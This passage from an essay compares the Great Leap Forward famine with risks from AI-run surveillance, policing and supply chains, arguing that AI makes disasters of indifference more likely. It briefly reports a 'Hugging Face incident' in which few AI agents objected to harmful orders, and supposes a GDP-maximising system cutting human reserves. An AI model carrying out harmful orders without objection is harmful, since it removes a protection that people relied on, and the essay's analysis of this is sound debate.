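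People in China also survived by breaking the rules, eating unripe crops from the fields and trading food on the black market. After the summer of 1960, officials sometimes pretended not to notice. Automated surveillance could stop such evasion, and an automated police force would not ignore it unless someone had designed it to. Developers can train AI systems to refuse harmful orders, which might replace some of the protection that reluctant officials provide. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging because very few of the agents objected.

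The last brake was that the government could change its policy. It still had grain reserves and a population that knew how to farm, so families could cook and grow some of their own food again once it let them. A country that let AI systems run its farms and supply chains for a generation might no longer have the skills or spare equipment to do without them. Keeping reserves, manual systems and trained people would preserve that option, but they cost money, and a system that maximised GDP would tend to cut them unless it expected to need them.

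AI therefore makes a disaster caused by ignorance less likely, but one caused by indifference more likely. The benefits could come first. Governments can already use AI to monitor harvests and prices, but machines cannot yet replace most of the people who grow and deliver food. Until they can, a government would still need its population, and would have better warning of food shortages than Mao's planners had. The danger would increase later if machines took over the physical work and officials had come to trust the AI system because it had worked well.
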